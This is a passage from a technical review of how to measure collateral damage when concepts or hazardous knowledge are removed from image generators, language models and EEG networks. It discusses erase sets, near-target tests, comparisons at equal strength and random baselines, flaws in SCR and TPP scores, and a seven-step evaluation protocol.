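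Saha and colleagues also found damage that an ordinary recognition test would miss. Their prompts gave an attribute to the target and named a second object, such as a wooden bench and a bird. The original model wrongly gave the second object the attribute 35.0 percent of the time. After removal, the rate rose to between 52.1 percent (UCE) and 61.1 percent (SPM). Some images showed a wooden bird, which a test that checked only for birds would have counted as a success.

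The tree gives a yes-or-no answer for every description, even when people might not. Every object comes in every material, so the erase set for "cat" includes a small blue metallic cat. Whether a metal cat is a cat is a borderline question, and Hampton found that people disagree on such questions.

Researchers could instead ask people whether someone who wanted the target concept removed would also want each test concept removed. Suppose 90 percent say yes for kittens, 50 percent for wildcats and 5 percent for lynxes. Reporting the loss on each concept next to these percentages lets readers choose their own cutoff and see whether the ranking of methods depends on it. A ripple curve has a similar advantage, but uses distance instead of human ratings.

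The erase set can be even harder to define for a language model. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) gives the example of a question about treating migraines with Botox, which involves both ordinary medicine and knowledge relevant to biological weapons. An unlearned fact can also be inferred from other facts. In an example from *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025), a model had unlearned that B+H Architects created Brookfield Place in Toronto. A second model could still infer this from the facts that the firm is known for its work with Brookfield Office Properties and that this company owns Brookfield Place.

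Losing a supporting fact is damage if the goal is to remove only the target fact, but the model has to lose at least one supporting fact if the goal is to keep anyone from working out the target. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) describes benchmarks of both kinds. RWKU includes 11,379 questions about neighboring knowledge, while Eval-DU tests whether the target can still be deduced from what the model has kept, so the same model could do well on one and badly on the other.

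### Testing close to the target

Once researchers have chosen an erase set, they need control questions about closely related concepts outside it. Many studies of language models use only a broad test such as MMLU. If a test weights 50 subjects equally, a 30-point drop in one lowers the average by only 0.6 points.

In *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2026) measured how much damage such a test can miss. They used a language model to write 100 harmless, expert-level biology questions on subjects close to the hazardous ones in WMDP-Bio, and another 100 for cybersecurity. The table shows the biology results for the language model Zephyr 7B, in percent correct.

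| Method | Hazardous questions | MMLU | Harmless questions near the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 65.9 | 58.7 | 98 |
| RMU | 31.7 | 57.6 | 47 |
| ELM | 26.6 | 52.8 | 28 |
| NPO | 25.3 | 42.3 | 26 |
| SimNPO | 45.6 | 47.4 | 67 |

RMU lowered the MMLU score by about one point but lowered accuracy on questions near the target by 51 points. With only 100 questions, a score of 47 could easily be off by ten points, but that is far too little to explain the drop. A human expert checked the cybersecurity questions but not the biology ones, so some of the biology questions may be wrong or less harmless than intended.

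### Comparing methods at equal strength

SimNPO, a simplified version of NPO, seems to do the least damage near the target in this table, but it also left more hazardous knowledge in the model than any other method did. When Diamant and colleagues applied SimNPO to Llama 3 8B, it removed much more of that knowledge, with accuracy on the hazardous questions falling from 69.1 to 26.1 percent, but accuracy near the target also fell from 100 to 29 percent. SimNPO's apparent advantage on Zephyr may therefore come mostly from incomplete removal.

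This can reverse a ranking, as an invented example shows. Two methods remove "cat" from an image generator that originally draws each concept correctly 95 percent of the time. The near concept is "lynx", the middle one is "horse" and the far one is "house".

| Method and setting | Target | Near | Middle | Far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, default | 40 | 80 | 90 | 95 |
| B, default | 5 | 65 | 86 | 94 |
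| A, stronger | 5 | 45 | 78 | 93 |
| B, weaker | 40 | 88 | 93 | 95 |

Two methods of removing a concept should be compared at settings where they remove it equally well. At the default settings, method A lowers the model's score on lynxes by 15 points and method B lowers it by 30, but the model still draws cats 40 percent of the time with A and only 5 percent with B. When the researcher strengthens A to match B's 5 percent, A's loss on lynxes rises to 50 points, compared with B's 30. When the researcher instead weakens B to match A's 40 percent, B's loss falls to 7 points, compared with A's 15.

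Dividing damage by removal still makes A look better, because at the default settings A loses 0.27 points on lynxes for each point of removal and B loses 0.33. The ratio is misleading here because removing the last traces of the target does more damage per point than removing the rest. Researchers need to run each method at several strengths and compare the damage at the same level of removal. If one method does less damage at weak removal and the other does less at strong removal, neither is better overall.

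Researchers can also limit the damage and compare how much of the target remains, as Avitan and colleagues did with MANCE. Their surgicality score is the change in a probe's accuracy on a control concept, so an ideal edit scores zero. They limited the drop in accuracy to 1, 3, 5 or 10 percentage points. For each method that edits in stages, they chose the stage within each limit that left the least of the target. When the target was gender, the control was profession, a demanding choice because the two are correlated.

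Averaging leakage only over the cases that stay within the damage limit can make a method that often exceeds the limit look better than it is. With a limit of one point and the most strongly correlated controls, an earlier method called Obliviator stayed within the limit for only 2 of 40 facial attributes, far fewer than MANCE++. Obliviator's average leakage was close to zero only because the average left out the attributes that were hard to remove. Avitan and colleagues therefore also report how many cases each average covers.

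### Concepts the model barely knew

A model that barely knew a concept before the removal can lose little knowledge of it. On a four-option test, where chance is 25 percent, a drop from 35 to 30 percent removes half of the model's advantage over guessing, while a drop from 95 to 90 removes only 7 percent of it, though both are drops of five points. Dividing the loss by the original advantage distinguishes the two cases, but the result is unreliable for concepts the model barely knew, because an error of a few points in the original score can change it greatly.

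Researchers also often don't know whether a model had the target knowledge in the first place, as *Robust MLLM Unlearning via Visual Knowledge Distillation* (2025) explains. To ensure there is something to remove, most benchmarks for models that handle both images and text first fine-tune the model on invented facts, such as the profiles of fictional people, and then remove them. However, a model may store facts from brief fine-tuning differently from facts it learned in its original training, so the damage to related concepts may also differ.

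Discarding every neighboring concept that the model handles poorly would be a mistake, because the benchmark could then miss some of the most easily damaged concepts, such as oboes and bell cotes in NetFive. Researchers can report these concepts separately and leave them out of the main average.

### Probes and behavior

Two studies tested whether models use the information a probe can find. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), nonlinear probes at a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B recognized all five kinds of facts tested with more than 70 percent accuracy, but pushing the activations toward a particular answer at that layer had no effect. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) reports a similar result for a concept linked to a language model's mistakes on medical questions. A probe could read the concept with more than 80 percent accuracy,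 but pushing the activations along the probe's direction raised the model's accuracy by only 1.5 points, which could be due to chance. Pushing twice as hard lowered accuracy by 3.8 points.

If a probe still detects lynxes after an edit, that is weak evidence that the model can still draw them. Shi and colleagues likewise take a successful probe to support only a weak claim about a feature.

Measures based on a model's weights can also disagree with tests of its behavior. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), 11 of 12 versions of unlearned models scored at least as well as the original on the hazardous questions, so that test detected no unlearning. But a measure of changes to the weights classified six of the 11 as having mainly collateral effects. The paper leaves open whether the behavioral test missed real damage or the weights had changed without consequences.

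### Comparing an edit with a random one

Almost any large change to a network will harm the target concept, so a drop in that concept's score does not show that an edit specifically targeted it. Lehn-Schiøler, Kjær and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of EEG Foundation Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, included a random comparison in their measure. They studied three networks trained on EEGs (recordings of the brain's electrical activity). Their concepts included a patient's age, sex and medication, and whether the recording was abnormal.

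They trained sparse autoencoders on each network and ranked the latents by how closely they matched the direction of the target concept. Starting from the top of the ranking, they replaced a growing share *f* of the latents with fixed values, each latent's average in a comparison group such as normal recordings. At every step, two probes trained before the edits measured how well the target and one other concept could still be recognized. The basic score is the area between the two curves:

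Δ = ∫₀¹ (AUROC of the other concept − AUROC of the target) d*f*

They then repeated the procedure with the latents in random order and subtracted the average area. For example, suppose the target's AUROC averages 0.60 over the whole range of *f* and the other concept's averages 0.85, for an area of 0.25. If the averages in random order are 0.72 and 0.80, the area is 0.08 and the score is 0.17. Once *f* reaches 1, every latent has a fixed value and both concepts are gone in any order, so the score measures how much sooner the target disappears than the other concept.

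Together with the target's AUROC before any edit, this score separates three cases:

- A steerable concept is easy to recognize at first and has a high score. Age and abnormality were steerable in two layers of a network called SleepFM.
- An entangled concept is also easy to recognize, but its score is near zero because targeted edits are no more selective than random ones. This was true of abnormality in the representative layers of a network called REVE.
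- A weakly encoded concept has an AUROC below 0.7 from the start, so there is little to remove. Sex was weakly encoded in all three networks.

Without the initial AUROC, a weakly encoded concept could look like an entangled one, because both can have scores near zero. The researchers call an edit that ruins both the target concept and a related one a "wrecking ball".

The score measures damage to only one other concept, which was abnormality, or age when abnormality was the target. A high score therefore doesn't rule out damage to anything else. The score also averages over every value of *f*, including edits much stronger than a developer would use. Lehn-Schiøler and colleagues add that an edit can fail even when its latents seem to represent only one concept.

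Random comparisons can also show when the tool adds little. Shi and colleagues cite work in which autoencoders scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several tests, even though their directions had barely moved from their random starting values. A simple, deliberate edit is another useful comparison. *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (2026) tested 15 autoencoders as tools for changing a network's output, with every edit the same size. Thirteen did worse than a baseline that requires a single subtraction. According to the paper, results also varied so much between random seeds that a test with one seed is uninformative.

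### Testing the score itself

A score can be precise and still reward the wrong thing. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, examined two scores based on the experiments in which Marks and colleagues separated gender from profession. One, called spurious correlation removal (SCR), measures how much a probe trained on biased biographies improves when researchers switch off the latents most closely linked to gender. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) gives the formula:

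SCR = (*A*_after − *A*_before) / (*A*_unbiased − *A*_before)

Here *A*_before and *A*_after are the biased probe's accuracies at recognizing professions before and after the edit, and *A*_unbiased is the accuracy of a probe trained directly on profession. With the accuracies that Marks and colleagues reported for SHIFT, the score would be (88.5 − 61.9)/(93.0 − 61.9) = 0.86. The formula does not measure damage to a third concept.

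The other score, targeted probe perturbation (TPP), does include other concepts. It is the average drop in accuracy for the targeted concepts minus the average drop for the rest. But an edit that lowers accuracy by 40 points on the target and 30 on the others scores the same as one that lowers it by 10 on the target and leaves the others unchanged.

Chanin tested both scores on artificial data with 16,384 known features, using 35 trained autoencoders and an "oracle" that had the exact directions and values of the 4,096 most frequent features. At the standard setting, which switches off ten latents, the oracle got a lower SCR score than 11 of the 35 trained autoencoders. When Chanin switched off 50 latents or more, better autoencoders tended to get lower SCR scores. At its standard setting, TPP had essentially no correlation with how closely an autoencoder's directions matched the true ones.

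Both scores also failed a simple check on a real language model, Gemma-2-2B: with 500 latents switched off, the scores fell as the autoencoders trained, as if training made the autoencoders worse. Repeated measurements of the same autoencoder also varied widely. With 50 latents switched off, its average TPP score was 0.094, and two single measurements would have to differ by 0.083 before the difference was reliable. Chanin recommends using neither score. The audit concerned the quality of autoencoders, but anyone who uses these scores to compare removal methods faces the same problems.

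Combining several good measures into one number can also mislead. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) averages scores for forgetting, general usefulness and resistance to recovering the removed knowledge. Two methods with quite different strengths tied for first at 0.647, and the paper warns that the ranking depends on how the scores are combined. One method may have appeared resistant to recovery partly because it left the model generally unable to answer questions. Such a model can't reveal hazardous knowledge either, so general damage can raise an average that is meant to penalize it.

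### A protocol for measuring damage

A study can avoid most of these problems by following seven steps:

1. Before the removal, write down what should disappear with the target, and have people rate the borderline concepts.
2. Choose test concepts at several distances, including some that look unlike the target but often appear with it. Leave some close neighbors off any list that the method protects.
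3. Test the original model on all of them, and report the ones it handles poorly in a separate group.
4. Run every method at several strengths and with several random seeds. Compare damage at the same level of removal, and say how often each method failed to reach that level.
5. Repeat the test with a random edit of the same size and with a simple baseline.
6. Judge damage by what the model writes or draws, including mistakes such as a wooden bird. Use probes to help explain the damage, not as a substitute for testing behavior.
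7. Report the target and each distance separately. Before relying on any combined score, check that it ranks a perfect removal above a flawed one and a ruined model below both.
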